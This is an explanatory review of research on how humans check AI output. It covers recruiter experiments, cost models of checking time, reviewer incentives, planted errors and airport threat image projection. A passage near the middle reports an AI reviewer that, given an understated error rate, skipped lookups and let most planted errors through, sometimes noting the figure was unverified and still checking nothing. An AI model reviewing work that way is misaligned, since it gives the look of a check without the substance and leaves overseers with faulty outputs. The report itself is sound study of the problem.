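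Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters through a freelancing website for an hour each and paid them about $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter decided which of 44 job applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview for a software job. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey of adults who had taken a mathematics test, so the right answers were known. The recruiters clicked buttons to reveal parts of each application, which let Dell'Acqua measure their effort in clicks as well as seconds.

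A random quarter of the recruiters had no AI. The others had a "bad" AI that was right 75% of the time, a "good" one that was right 85% of the time, or a perfect one, and were told roughly how accurate it was. After 12 practice applications with feedback, eight of them with the AI, the recruiters judged the remaining 32 without feedback. The results below cover those 32 applications and the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. The figure for each AI group is the average for recruiters without AI plus Dell'Acqua's estimate of that AI's effect.

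| | No AI | Bad AI | Good AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| AI recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |

The clearest difference is that recruiters with the bad AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the good one, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. They did not click significantly more often, so they seem to have thought longer about much the same information.

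The extra time brought little or no gain in correct decisions. Recruiters with the bad AI were right one percentage point more often, which could easily be chance (P = .52). The P value implies a 95% interval from about 2 points in the good AI's favour to 4 points in the bad AI's favour. The headline finding, that recruiters did better with the bad AI, comes from a measure that also counts their confidence. The difference on that measure was 0.21 points on a ten-point scale, with a P value of .05 or .06 depending on the statistical controls. Because accuracy was almost equal, most of this difference must come from recruiters with the bad AI being more confident when they were right, or less confident when they were wrong.

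Dell'Acqua does not report D, the share of the AI's errors that recruiters rejected, but we can estimate it from the table. Recruiters decide correctly when they follow a right recommendation or reject a wrong one. They follow a recommendation either when it is right or when it is wrong. If we subtract the share they followed from the share they got right, the right recommendations they followed cancel out, leaving

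correct − followed = qD − q(1 − D) = q(2D − 1)

With the good AI, q is 0.15 and the difference is 0.5 percentage points, so D is about 0.52. With the bad AI, q is 0.25 and the difference is 22.3 points, so D is about 0.95.

On these estimates, D nearly doubled when the AI's error rate rose from 15% to 25%. But it's hard to believe that the recruiters caught 95% of the bad AI's errors, since they got 28% of applications wrong on their own. They also followed its recommendations less often than we would expect if they had ignored it. A recruiter who is right 72% of the time and an AI that is right 75% of the time should agree on about 61% of applications, even if their mistakes are unrelated. One possible explanation is that the bad AI did worse than usual on the last 32 applications. If it was right on only 60% of them, D would be 0.78. The estimate for the good AI stays near one half for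 any plausible error rate.

D could also have been higher with the bad AI because its mistakes were easier to spot. The two systems used different algorithms, and the bad AI may have made some obvious errors that the better one avoided. Recruiters would then have caught a larger share of its errors even if they had checked both systems equally hard. D could likewise fall when a company upgrades its AI, because the remaining errors are likely to be subtler. The flight simulator experiment didn't have this problem, since the computer missed the same kinds of fault at both levels of reliability.

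### Popular accounts and the AI on its own

Ethan Mollick describes the experiment in his book *Co-Intelligence*, and Big Think published part of the passage. He writes that recruiters with the good AI became lazy and less skilled, followed it blindly, did not improve over time, and made worse decisions than recruiters with the bad AI or no AI.

Several of these claims go beyond the paper. Recruiters with the good AI were right slightly more often than those with no AI, though the difference could be chance. They also spent about as much time on each application and clicked about as often. They rejected about a quarter of the AI's recommendations, so they weren't following it blindly. It is more accurate to say the bad AI made people work harder than usual than to say the good AI made them lazy. Dell'Acqua did not retest the recruiters without the AI, so the experiment can't show whether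 they became less skilled.

The paper's abstract supports the claim about improvement, reporting that recruiters with the bad AI learned to work with it better and improved. But the detailed results show similar improvement in every group that had an imperfect AI or none. Between the first 16 and last 16 main applications, the share of correct decisions rose by about 3 percentage points with the bad AI, 3.5 with the good AI and 3 with no AI.

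Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, makes the more basic criticism that the AI would have done about as well or better alone. The bad AI was right 75% of the time, and recruiters who used it were right 75.4% of the time. The good AI was right 85% of the time, but recruiters who used it were right only 74.4% of the time.

The estimate of D implies that, in every 100 applications, recruiters corrected about 8 of the good AI's 15 errors but overturned about 18 of its 85 correct recommendations. Review therefore made the results worse, even before counting the recruiters' time. The fixed-D formula can't show this because it leaves out false alarms.

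Collins concludes that people should be removed from simple prediction tasks like this one. That makes sense when the AI's accuracy is well established and the reviewer knows nothing the AI doesn't. It is less convincing when reviewers have information of their own, the case that most concerns Dell'Acqua, or when the law requires a person to check the decision.

The comparison also provides the benchmark that the flight-simulator studies lacked, at least for accuracy. A recruiter who is right 72% of the time should reject advice that is right 85% of the time only with a specific reason to doubt it. By that standard, recruiters with the good AI overruled it too often. Those with the perfect AI had been told that it was almost always correct, but they spent 19 seconds on each application and rejected 15% of its recommendations. Even if their attention fell, they did not rely on the AI more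 than its accuracy warranted.

Collins also doubts that the difference between the good and bad AI would replicate for accuracy, but is more optimistic about time. One reason for the doubt is that the recruiters' instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. Recruiters were told that the good AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the bad one had performed "well" and made "some". Collins suspects that people respond more to words like these than to the difference between 75% and 85%.

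The recruiters could have learned little about the AI's accuracy from their own experience. In the eight practice applications with AI, they could expect to see about one mistake from the good system and two from the bad one, and roughly a quarter of those with the good system would have seen none. They probably relied mainly on what they had been told. If so, the experiment tested how people respond to a system's reputation. In a workplace, that reputation may come from a vendor's brochure and can stay the same long after the real error rate has changed.

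## How much a cost-minimising reviewer checks as AI improves

The flight-simulator and recruiter experiments show that people check some reliable systems less, but not how much they should have checked. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates this for a reviewer who chooses how long to spend on each output to minimise total cost. This reviewer catches a smaller share of errors as the AI improves, because long checks stop being worth the time.

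### Choosing how long to check

Suppose that an AI system drafts short reports and a reviewer compares each draft with its sources. A draft contains an error with probability q. If there is one, the reviewer takes κ minutes on average to find it, and the chance of finding it in the next minute stays the same however long the search has lasted. The chance of finding it within V minutes is then

D = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

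If κ is 5, the reviewer finds 63% of errors in five minutes and 86% in ten, so the second five minutes adds much less than the first. The formula comes from search theory, which B. O. Koopman set out in a 1946 report for the US Navy.

Repairing an error takes R minutes. An error that escapes costs C minutes of someone's time later, so finding it saves C − R. In minutes per output,

review value = q(C − R)(1 − e^(−V/κ)) − V

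The reviewer should continue for as long as another minute of checking saves more than a minute. After V minutes, checking saves q(C − R)e^(−V/κ)/κ minutes per minute. Setting this equal to 1 and writing q† for κ/(C − R) gives the best checking time:

V = κ ln(q/q†)

At that point D is 1 − q†/q, so the escape rate, q(1 − D), equals q† for any AI error rate q above q†. If q is below q†, even the first moment of checking costs more than it saves, so the reviewer should not check at all.

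This makes q† the break-even error rate. It agrees with the earlier formula, c/(DL), for a very short check. Here L, the loss that review prevents, is C − R, and c/D, the check's cost divided by its chance of success, is κ.

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and C is 600 minutes (ten hours), so q† is about 0.85%. In the table, the net saving is the review value, and the total cost includes checking, repairs and escaped errors.

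| Error rate | Checking time (minutes) | D | Escape rate | Net saving (minutes) | Total cost (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 0.85% | 42 | 18.3 |
| 2% | 4.3 | 58% | 0.85% | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 0.85% | 0.07 | 5.9 |
| 0.8% | 0 | 0% | 0.80% | 0 | 4.8 |

As the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, D drops from 92% to 15%, but the same share of outputs is wrong after review and the total cost falls by two-thirds. A manager who measured only D would miss this and be alarmed by the drop. If the manager made reviewers keep spending 12.3 minutes on each draft at an error rate of 2%, D would stay at 92%, but each check would save only 10.8 minutes. Checks of that length take more time than they save once the error rate falls below about 2.3%. A reviewer who can shorten them still saves time by checking until the error rate reaches 0.85%.

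The reviewer stops checking altogether at q†, which does no harm because review no longer saves anything by then. The first minute of checking is the most productive, so if it isn't worthwhile, no later minute is. The savings also shrink to zero gradually. At an error rate of 1%, the reviewer spends about 50 seconds on each draft, and skipping the check would waste only about four seconds per draft.

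Starting a check may also take a fixed amount of time, such as a minute to open the source files. The reviewer should then stop checking once the error rate falls to about 1.5%. D would otherwise have been 44% at that point, so review ends abruptly, but each skipped check would have saved less than the minute needed to start it.

As long as the reviewer still checks outputs, a more accurate AI system makes the work faster but no more accurate. Making outputs easier to check makes the work both faster and more accurate. If links to the sources cut κ from 5 minutes to 2.5, the escape rate would halve, and the total cost at an error rate of 10% would fall from 18.3 minutes to 11.4. Halving the AI's error rate instead would lower the total cost only to 14.4 minutes and leave the escape rate unchanged.

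The ideal observer in the visual search calculations missed rare targets to avoid false alarms, but Lijo's reviewer raises no false alarms and misses more errors only to save time. Real reviewers may miss errors for both reasons.

### Reviewers who trust the AI too much

Reviewers choose how long to check based on the error rate they expect, which may be wrong. Someone who thinks errors are m times rarer than they are will check for κ ln m fewer minutes, which raises the escape rate from q† to mq†. The extra escapes add (m − 1)q†(C − R) minutes per output, which equals (m − 1)κ. Subtracting the κ ln m minutes saved on checking leaves a net loss of κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per output.

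The next table shows what happens in the same example when the true error rate is 10%.

| Believed error rate | Checking time (minutes) | D | Escape rate | Loss from the mistaken belief (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 | 96% | 0.4% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 0.8% | 0 |
| 5% | 8.9 | 83% | 1.7% | 1.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 | 58% | 4.2% | 12 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 8.5% | 33.5 |

Misjudging the error rate by a factor of two adds little time in either direction. Larger mistakes matter much more if they lead to too little checking. Underestimating the error rate tenfold adds 33.5 minutes per output, while overestimating it tenfold adds 7.

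The reviewer in the last row looks productive because they finish each draft about 12 minutes sooner than a well-informed colleague. But they have the same checking time and the same D as a well-informed reviewer whose AI is wrong 1% of the time. An organisation therefore can't tell from D alone whether its reviewers are checking too little, and also needs to know the true error rate.

The loss formula holds only when q is greater than mq†, where the overtrusting reviewer still does some checking. Between q† and mq†, this reviewer checks nothing and loses the whole value of review. For example, a reviewer who believes the error rate is 0.2% when it is 2% loses 2.5 minutes per output, not the 33.5 minutes the formula gives. Below q†, overtrust causes no loss because the optimal amount of checking is zero.

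People could come to trust an AI system too much if a software update makes it worse and nobody notices, as Clauser warned could happen in mammography, or if reviewers estimate its error rate from the errors they catch. The safest way to justify skipping review is to audit a sample thoroughly. Lijo calculates that it takes 352 audited drafts without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%. A system with a true error rate of 0.4%, less than half that threshold, would have only about a 24% chance of passing this test.

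### Where the formulas fail

The model assumes each draft contains at most one important error, repairs always work, and reviewers raise no false alarms. It also assumes the reviewer minimises total cost, including the cost of errors that others deal with later. A reviewer who ignores part of that cost will check too little, even with correct beliefs.

The constant escape rate depends on the exponential formula for D. Lijo also tried detection curves in which an error becomes easier or harder to find as the search goes on. With those curves, checking time no longer rose in proportion to the logarithm of the error rate, and the escape rate changed as the AI improved. The escape rate also isn't constant when the reviewer uses a short checklist, because a reviewer who completes it may catch everything.

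The reviewer in the model also sets a checking time in advance and reads for that long even after finding an error. If the reviewer instead stops at the first error, slightly more errors escape as the AI improves, although the total cost still falls. The escape rate is 0.60% when 30% of drafts are wrong, 0.77% when 10% are, and 0.84% when 2% are. A reviewer who has found nothing stops once the chance that the draft still contains an error has dropped to q†, so the escape rate is q† times the share of drafts in which the reviewer found nothing. That share is larger when the AI is better.

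The finding about overtrust holds more generally. Lijo proves that, for any detection curve, a reviewer who believes errors are rarer will never choose to check for longer or let fewer errors through, because that belief lowers the expected benefit of each extra minute of checking but not its cost. The exact loss still depends on the exponential formula.

Holding κ constant is a more serious limitation for predicting human behaviour. The model's reviewer finds errors as quickly after a long day or a hundred correct drafts as at the start. If people find errors more slowly when errors are rare or when they are tired, κ will rise as the AI improves or the workload grows. That would raise q†, so more errors would escape and the reviewer should stop checking sooner.

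### A test on an AI reviewer

Lijo tested two of the model's predictions on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer checked AI-drafted briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings, and it could look up the source of each figure. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the drafts. He told the reviewer to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

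In 120 reviews where the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more when errors were more common. But it did not adjust gradually, as the model predicts. In 96% of reviews it looked up either nothing or all nine figures. At an error rate of 2%, it looked up nothing in about three-quarters of reviews, while at 10% and above it always looked up all nine.

Partial checks would have been useful. In a separate test, one lookup caught 32% of planted errors, three caught 48% and nine caught them all. With an error rate of 2%, one lookup would have taken 3 minutes and saved 3.8 on average, so it was slightly better than not checking. The reviewer seems to have compared a full check with no check and ignored the options in between.

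Lijo tested overtrust with 40 drafts, 12 of which (30%) contained a planted error. When the instructions gave the correct error rate, the reviewer caught every error. When they gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer made 7.2 fewer lookups per draft and missed 9 of the 12 errors, so the share of errors caught (D) fell from 100% to 25% and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure (the 95% interval for the increase is 10 to 35 percentage points). Based on the times given in the instructions, the reviewer saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of later work.

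The extra errors came entirely from the reviewer checking less. Whenever it looked up a source that showed a figure was wrong, it corrected the brief. Adding a warning to treat claims about the AI's record as unverified did not clearly help, since 17.5% of briefs still had a wrong figure. In 26 of the 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

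The experiment supports the claim that understating the error rate leads to faster, worse review, at least for this AI model. It did not test whether the escape rate stays constant as the AI improves, because nine lookups caught every planted error and there were almost no errors to catch at low error rates. It is also not evidence about people, as Lijo acknowledges. The AI reviewer had the costs and the error rate in its instructions and could do the arithmetic, whereas human reviewers rarely know either number.

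### When the worker and the employer have different stakes

In Lijo's model, a reviewer with correct beliefs always gains from a better AI system. The reviewer could check for as long as before and face fewer errors, so the lowest achievable cost must fall. In other models from 2026, however, better AI can make the result worse.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) adds the option of doing the task without AI. A worker who uses AI decides how hard to check its output, with diminishing returns like those in Lijo's model, and redoes the task after finding an error. Although workers know how accurate the AI is, their best choice may not suit the employer, who usually has more to lose from a failure and bears only part of the cost of the worker's effort.

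Better AI can then give a worker who is bad at checking a reason to stop doing the task properly. This example uses Huang and colleagues' illustrative values, with a worker who succeeds 75% of the time alone and can't spot the AI's errors. Succeeding rather than failing is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer. Suppose the effort of doing the task reduces the worker's payoff by 1 unit and the employer's by 0.3.

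Working alone, the worker succeeds 75% of the time. If the AI succeeds 65% of the time, handing over the task would save the worker 1 unit of effort but lose them 1.4 units from extra failures, so they do it themselves. If the AI improves to 70%, the worker would lose only 0.7 units from extra failures, so they hand over the task. The employer then loses 1.3 units from the extra failures and saves 0.3, so the AI's improvement leaves it 1 unit worse off. With these numbers, the employer does worse than it would without AI whenever the AI's success rate is between about 68% and 74%.

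The switch is sudden because a small improvement in the AI can change which option the worker prefers. Workers who are good at checking don't cause this problem, since their checks can make the combined result better than either the worker or the AI alone. The problem also doesn't arise if the worker and the employer put the same value on everything. Mistaken beliefs about the AI can make matters worse. Workers who overestimate it hand over too much, while those who underestimate it do more by hand, which reduces both the gains and the losses from using it.

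Huang and colleagues show how to estimate the model's quantities from real work, using one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays. The clinician working alone got every finding right in 45% of cases, compared with 37% for the AI alone and 39.5% for the clinician using the AI. From this they infer that the clinician detected only 9% of the AI's errors. But the AI alone was right in 14 cases and the clinician using it in 15, so the estimate depends on a single X-ray. They present it as an illustration, and it provides no real support for the model.

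### When trust grows faster than accuracy

*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) attributes the problem to mistaken beliefs. A worker sets up a project, the AI attempts it, and the worker then spends time reviewing and correcting the result. The worker has a fixed number of hours and tries to complete as many successful projects as possible, so time spent on one project leaves less for others.

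As the AI improves, a worker who knows its true failure rate reviews less and takes on more projects, and the number completed successfully never falls. That number can fall if the worker overestimates how much the AI has improved. The AI's failure rate is e^(−αs), where s is the AI's scale, measured logarithmically, and α is how quickly failures decline as scale increases. The worker knows s but may overestimate α. A worker who thinks α is twice its true value expects a failure rate equal to the square of the true one, so they expect 10% when it is really 32%, and 1% when it is really 10%.

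The table applies the model to an eight-hour day. Each project takes 45 minutes to set up, and the worker needs an average of five minutes to correct a failure. These numbers are only for illustration.

| True failure rate | Believed failure rate | Successful projects a day, correct belief | Successful projects a day, mistaken belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (AI is no help) | 100% | 7.7 | 7.7 |
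| 60% | 36% | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| 32% | 10% | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| 10% | 1% | 9.6 | 9.6 |

When the true failure rate falls to 32%, the mistaken worker stops reviewing. The worker then attempts 10.7 projects a day, but almost a third of them fail, which leaves fewer successes than with no useful AI. Output recovers as the AI improves further. By the time the true failure rate is 10%, a well-informed worker would also have stopped reviewing, so the mistaken belief no longer does any harm.

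In this model, the worker underestimates failures by a larger factor as the AI improves, from 1.7 when the true rate is 60% to 10 when it is 10%. If the factor stayed constant, better AI would still lower the total cost in Lijo's model, although the reviewer would waste some of the benefit. But suppose an AI's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, and its reputation improves so much that a previously well-informed reviewer now believes the rate is 0.5%. In Lijo's example, the reviewer would stop checking and the total cost would rise from 18 to 30 minutes per output.

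Whether better AI backfires in this way therefore depends on how quickly people's trust in it rises compared with its accuracy. Qi and Wang argue that mistaken beliefs might last because AI performs very differently from task to task, new systems arrive before people have learned the limits of the old ones, and people who override the AI often never find out whether it was right. These reasons make it plausible that people often misjudge AI, but not that they overestimate it more as it improves. Workers could also trust the AI too little, in which case better AI still raises output, but more slowly.

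When workers overtrust the AI, the employer's profit can fall faster than output, because workers start more projects and the employer pays for the AI on each one. Slight undertrust may help the employer by encouraging workers to spend longer on each project.

### When the worker decides before seeing the output

Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) show in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* that output can fall even when workers know exactly how reliable the AI is. In their model, the worker chooses how much effort to make before seeing whether the AI's output is good.

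In a simple case, full effort guarantees a success worth 1 and costs the worker 0.2. Without effort, the task succeeds only if the AI works. If the AI fails 21% of the time, effort is worth its cost and every task succeeds. If the failure rate drops to 19%, effort is no longer worth its cost and 19% of tasks fail, so a slightly more reliable AI system cuts output by almost a fifth. Dell'Acqua's model of recruiters works in much the same way.

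The worker's choice is reasonable, because it saves effort worth 0.2 and lowers average output by only 0.19. The result is worse only if we count output and ignore effort, as Aouad and colleagues do in their main results. An employer may well see it that way if the burden of the effort falls on the worker. Aouad and colleagues also consider workers who lose skill when they make less effort, and report that in the long run welfare can fall even after counting the effort saved.

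Output can also fall if the AI does more of the task when it works but fails just as often. Workers respond by doing less themselves, so less gets done whenever the AI fails. Whether this outweighs the gain depends on how returns to effort diminish. Suppose total input x, from the worker and the AI together, produces x − x²/2. Workers then reduce their effort by exactly as much as the AI contributes on average. Average input stays the same but varies more from task to task, and because returns diminish, average output falls. Output rises instead if returns diminish quickly at first and then more slowly.

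The problem disappears if workers can judge the AI's output perfectly before deciding how hard to work, because they can then save their effort for the failures. Imperfect judgment does not always remove it. Reviewers of finished work see it before deciding how hard to check, which should help when errors are easy to spot.

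## Paying reviewers and planting known errors

Lijo's reviewer bears the loss from every error they miss, so they have good reason to check. Most reviewers are employees who do the checking but don't bear those losses. Their employer usually can't see how hard they check, but it can pay them by results, such as the share of finished outputs that are correct. Keeping people checking this way becomes very expensive as an AI system improves.

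### The contracting paradox

In a 2025 paper, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named this problem the human–AI contracting paradox. When the AI is nearly always right, a reviewer who skips the check will still nearly always submit correct work, so the employer must offer a large reward to make checking worth the effort. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's publication, an employer may then sensibly delay adopting better AI, drop review and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

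Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. In their simplest example, the reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which is also the chance of catching an error, so D = e. Effort costs the reviewer e²/2, so each increase in effort costs more than the last. If the employer pays R for each correct output, the reviewer's expected payoff per output is

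R(1 − q + qe) − e²/2

The part in brackets is the share of outputs that end up correct, either because the AI got them right (1 − q) or because the reviewer corrected them (qe). Extra effort raises expected pay at a rate of Rq and the cost of effort at a rate of e, so the reviewer's best choice is e = Rq. To sustain an effort of 0.5, the employer must pay R = 0.5/q.

| Error rate | Reward per correct output | Average pay per output | Part of that pay earned by correcting errors |
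|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 | 0.25 |

The reviewer's effort costs only 0.125 per output, and corrections earn 0.25 at every error rate. The rest of the employer's payment rewards outputs that the AI got right by itself.

In theory, the employer could avoid this by fining reviewers for errors. It could pay 0.375 for every output and fine the reviewer 0.5/q for each wrong one. This would produce the same effort for an average pay of 0.125 per output. But at an error rate of 0.1%, the fine would be 500, more than the pay for 1,300 outputs. Yin and colleagues rule this out by assuming pay can't be negative, which is realistic for most jobs.

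There is some evidence that people make less effort when they expect the AI to be right. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people in an online fact-checking experiment did so when the AI's predictions were confident.

Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* suggests that oversight costs less when the AI is predictably good at some tasks and predictably bad at others. Suppose an AI system gets 1% of its outputs wrong, but all the errors fall in one tenth of the outputs, which reviewers can identify in advance. The error rate in that tenth is 10%, so a reward of 5 is enough there, and nobody needs to check the rest. The article also reports that Cachon recommends making inspection faster or easier. In Yin and colleagues' example, halving the cost of effort halves the reward needed.

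### Spot checks, batch bonuses and bounties

Yin and colleagues prove that the problem affects every linear pay rule, meaning one that adds a fixed amount for each correct output. If reviewers care only about their average pay, the employer must pay at least C/q per output to sustain a given level of effort, where C depends on that level. Random spot checks don't lower this payment, because an employer that checks one output in 20 must pay 20 times as much for each correct one it checks.

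They also show that if pay depends only on which finished outputs are correct, and never falls when more are correct, average pay must rise at least in proportion to log(1/q) as the error rate q falls. It must rise faster if reviewers value each extra dollar less than the last. When q falls from 10% to 0.1%, log(1/q) triples, while 1/q grows a hundredfold.

The proof of the general bound requires one pay rule to sustain effort at every error rate, but an employer that knows the error rate can choose a rule to suit it. At an error rate of 1%, it could pay a bonus of 82 whenever all 100 outputs in a batch are correct. At 0.1%, it could pay 824 for a perfect batch of 1,000. Both bonuses sustain an effort of 0.5 in the simple example and cost about 0.5 per output on average. However, the employer would have to verify every output in the batch, and an employer that can do that has little need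 for the reviewer.

A more practical option is to pay reviewers a bounty for each wrong output they correct. The bounds don't cover this bounty because it depends on whether the AI was wrong as well as on the finished output. The bounty has to be 0.5/q, the same as the reward in the table, but the employer pays it only for real corrections. It costs an average of 0.25 per output at any error rate, and the employer has to verify only the outputs that reviewers change.

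However, at an error rate of 0.1%, a reviewer making an effort of 0.5 would earn a bounty of 500 about once every 2,000 outputs. Few people would work steadily for such a rare reward, and anyone who dislikes risk would want a larger one. The employer would also need to know the error rate and raise the bounty each time the AI improved.

### A bonus for planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors instead. The employer inserts errors into the AI's output on a random share ρ of items whose right answers it knows, and pays the reviewer a bonus b for each one corrected. The marginal return to effort is now ρb and the marginal cost is still e, so the reviewer chooses e = ρb, however accurate the AI is.

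With errors planted in 5% of items and a bonus of 10, effort is 0.5. The average bonus is 0.05 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.25 per item, the same as the average bounty, but the reviewer earns a bonus about once every 40 items. The employer can plant fewer errors if it pays a larger bonus for each one caught. Planting them in 1% of items with a bonus of 50 gives the same effort at the same average cost.

The test items must be ones the AI gets wrong. Many labelling companies already mix in items with known answers, but if the AI gets nearly all of those right, a reviewer can pass the test by copying the AI's answers.

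The guarantee depends on several assumptions. Reviewers know how many errors the employer plants and what it pays for catching them, and they choose their effort before they can tell which items contain planted errors. A given level of effort catches planted and real errors equally often. Reviewers never change a correct output to a wrong one, and extra items don't tire them. They also have to supply the right answer to earn the bonus. Otherwise, they could collect every bonus by objecting to everything.

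Above all, reviewers must be unable to tell planted errors from real ones. If they can recognise a third of the planted errors at a glance, they will earn the bonus on that third without effort. Effort then raises their bonus only on the other two-thirds, so they reduce it from 0.5 to 0.33. They will now catch 56% of the planted errors but only 33% of the real ones, compared with 50% of both before. The employer would pay slightly more in bonuses and see detection apparently improve, while reviewers missed more real errors.

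In simulations, Yin and colleagues' method cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by about 80% with survey data and 70% with protein data, partly by better choosing which items to send to people. But the simulated reviewers followed the effort formula exactly, so these results don't show how people would respond.

### Fictional weapons in real luggage

Employers were planting targets long before they had AI output to review. Schwaninger and Wales trace the principle to the psychologist Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 that it was often suggested for people monitoring radar and for industrial inspectors. Its best-known use is at airports, where it is called threat image projection. Software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, and the screener should report it like any other threat. The screener then learns from the software that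 the threat was fictional.

The United States Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses these images to keep screeners attentive and give them practice at detecting items they seldom see. Managers review each screener's results every month and send screeners who score below a target for more training. The European Union has a similar rule, under which screeners who fall short must also pass a test before they return to work. The practice is still current in 2026, as STAC's *Bibliothèque d’images fictives ou d’images de menaces (TIP)* (2026), a French government list of approved image libraries, includes several valid until the end of the year.

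These rules penalize poor results but don't reward good ones, so a screener comfortably above the minimum gains nothing from catching more. They are therefore not a test of Yin and colleagues' bonus.

In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) tested whether planted threats look real. They asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 images from the airport's own machines. After adjusting for how they had chosen the images, they found that screeners considered 34% unrealistic. Some showed a weapon passing through a solid object, such as the heel of a shoe, and others showed one where no terrorist would hide it, such as on top of a small purse. Screeners considered 65% of the images unrealistic when the software had put the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it had used a bag.

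Screeners at this airport caught 88% of the projected threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues think this probably overstates the share of real threats they would catch, because unrealistic images should be easier to spot. The scores are more useful for comparing screeners, since people who catch more projected threats also do better on a certification test. An organisation that plants errors in AI output should be equally cautious about treating the catch rate for those errors as D.

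Poor record-keeping can also weaken these programs. The US government's audit office, GAO, reported in 2016 that nearly 14% of airports had sent the TSA no projection results for fiscal year 2013. The TSA was using incomplete data to decide which images were too easy or too hard, and it did not analyse the results for national trends.

The TSA also runs covert tests, in which people the screeners don't recognise try to carry prohibited items through a checkpoint. Because the items are real, they can't look like software artefacts. But these tests take much more work, and GAO's figure of roughly 6,500 tests a year comes to about 15 per airport.

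It's hard to tell how much projection improves the detection of real threats. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which airports that adopted projection had higher detection rates than those that had not, and screeners found their work more engaging. But airports that adopt a new system early may differ in other ways, and the US results are secret.

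### Which rare targets benefit

Becker and colleagues tested planting in four laboratory experiments. Students searched displays of letter-like shapes for a target, and the researchers added "probe trials", extra displays that always contained one. In most of the experiments, a red circle showed students where the target was after they answered a probe trial. All the results below are for the ordinary displays, which gave no feedback.

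In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among L shapes. One in ten of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T, and adding 50 probes, all containing a T, raised the share to one in four. The students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays when probes were included, and false alarms stayed at around 2% or less. Putting the extra displays in a single block, with a T in half of them, worked about as well as scattering probes throughout.

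The second experiment had two possible targets, a T and an O. When every probe contained the same target, students got much better at finding that one and no better at finding the other. When the probes contained both, students improved more at finding the more common one. If this applies to AI output, planting wrong totals would do little to help reviewers notice invented quotations, or any other kind of error that nobody thought to plant.

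The third experiment used an eye tracker to find out why probes helped. With 80% of the probes showing one target and 20% the other, 32 students found 76% of the targets, compared with 68% without probes. In displays without a target, they looked at about 16 or 17 of the 24 shapes with or without probes, but with probes they looked first at shapes resembling the more common one. In the other three experiments, students with probes also took slightly longer to answer that a target was absent, so greater persistence may have helped too.

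In the fourth experiment, 81 students had the same mix of probes, but only about half of them got feedback. Detection rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the commonly probed target and from 66.9% to 69.9% for the other, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. The gains did not differ significantly between students with and without feedback, so Becker and colleagues conclude that probes work mainly by making the target seem more common. That is plausible, since rarity lowers detection in these tasks, but a moderate effect of feedback could easily go undetected with groups of about 40. The researchers still recommend giving feedback. Students without it missed about 30% of the probes, and a missed probe can't make targets seem more common.

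All of this evidence comes from students searching for simple shapes. Targets were fairly common even without probes, appearing in 10% or 20% of displays. Students almost never mistook another shape for a target, but reviewers of AI output must often judge doubtful cases, where becoming more willing to object can cause many false alarms.

### Planted tumours and double reading

Chen and Howe (2016) tested planting on harder judgments in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read every mammogram, and a third decides when they disagree. Chen and Howe asked whether one reader could do better than two if the time saved went into reading mammograms with planted cancers.

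Chen and Howe's participants were mainly students. In the double-reading condition, two people searched each image, and 4% of the images contained a target. In the other condition, one person searched each image, and about four in ten images were planted, which raised the share with targets to 44%. Chen and Howe told participants about the planted images because they thought hospitals could not deceive their radiologists. Other participants then reviewed the images that the pairs disagreed about in the first condition and the images that were flagged in the second.

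When the target was a letter on a noisy background, planting targets probably raised the hit rate and may have raised the false alarm rate too. There was weak evidence that people got better at telling targets from non-targets. The second experiment used fuzzy discs that looked more like tumours, with sharp-edged discs standing in for harmless lumps. The hit rate probably rose again, but the false alarm rate almost tripled, to about 20%, and there was no sign that people had become better at telling the two kinds of disc apart. Chen and Howe concluded that this false alarm rate would be too high for a screening service, and did not recommend a clinical trial.

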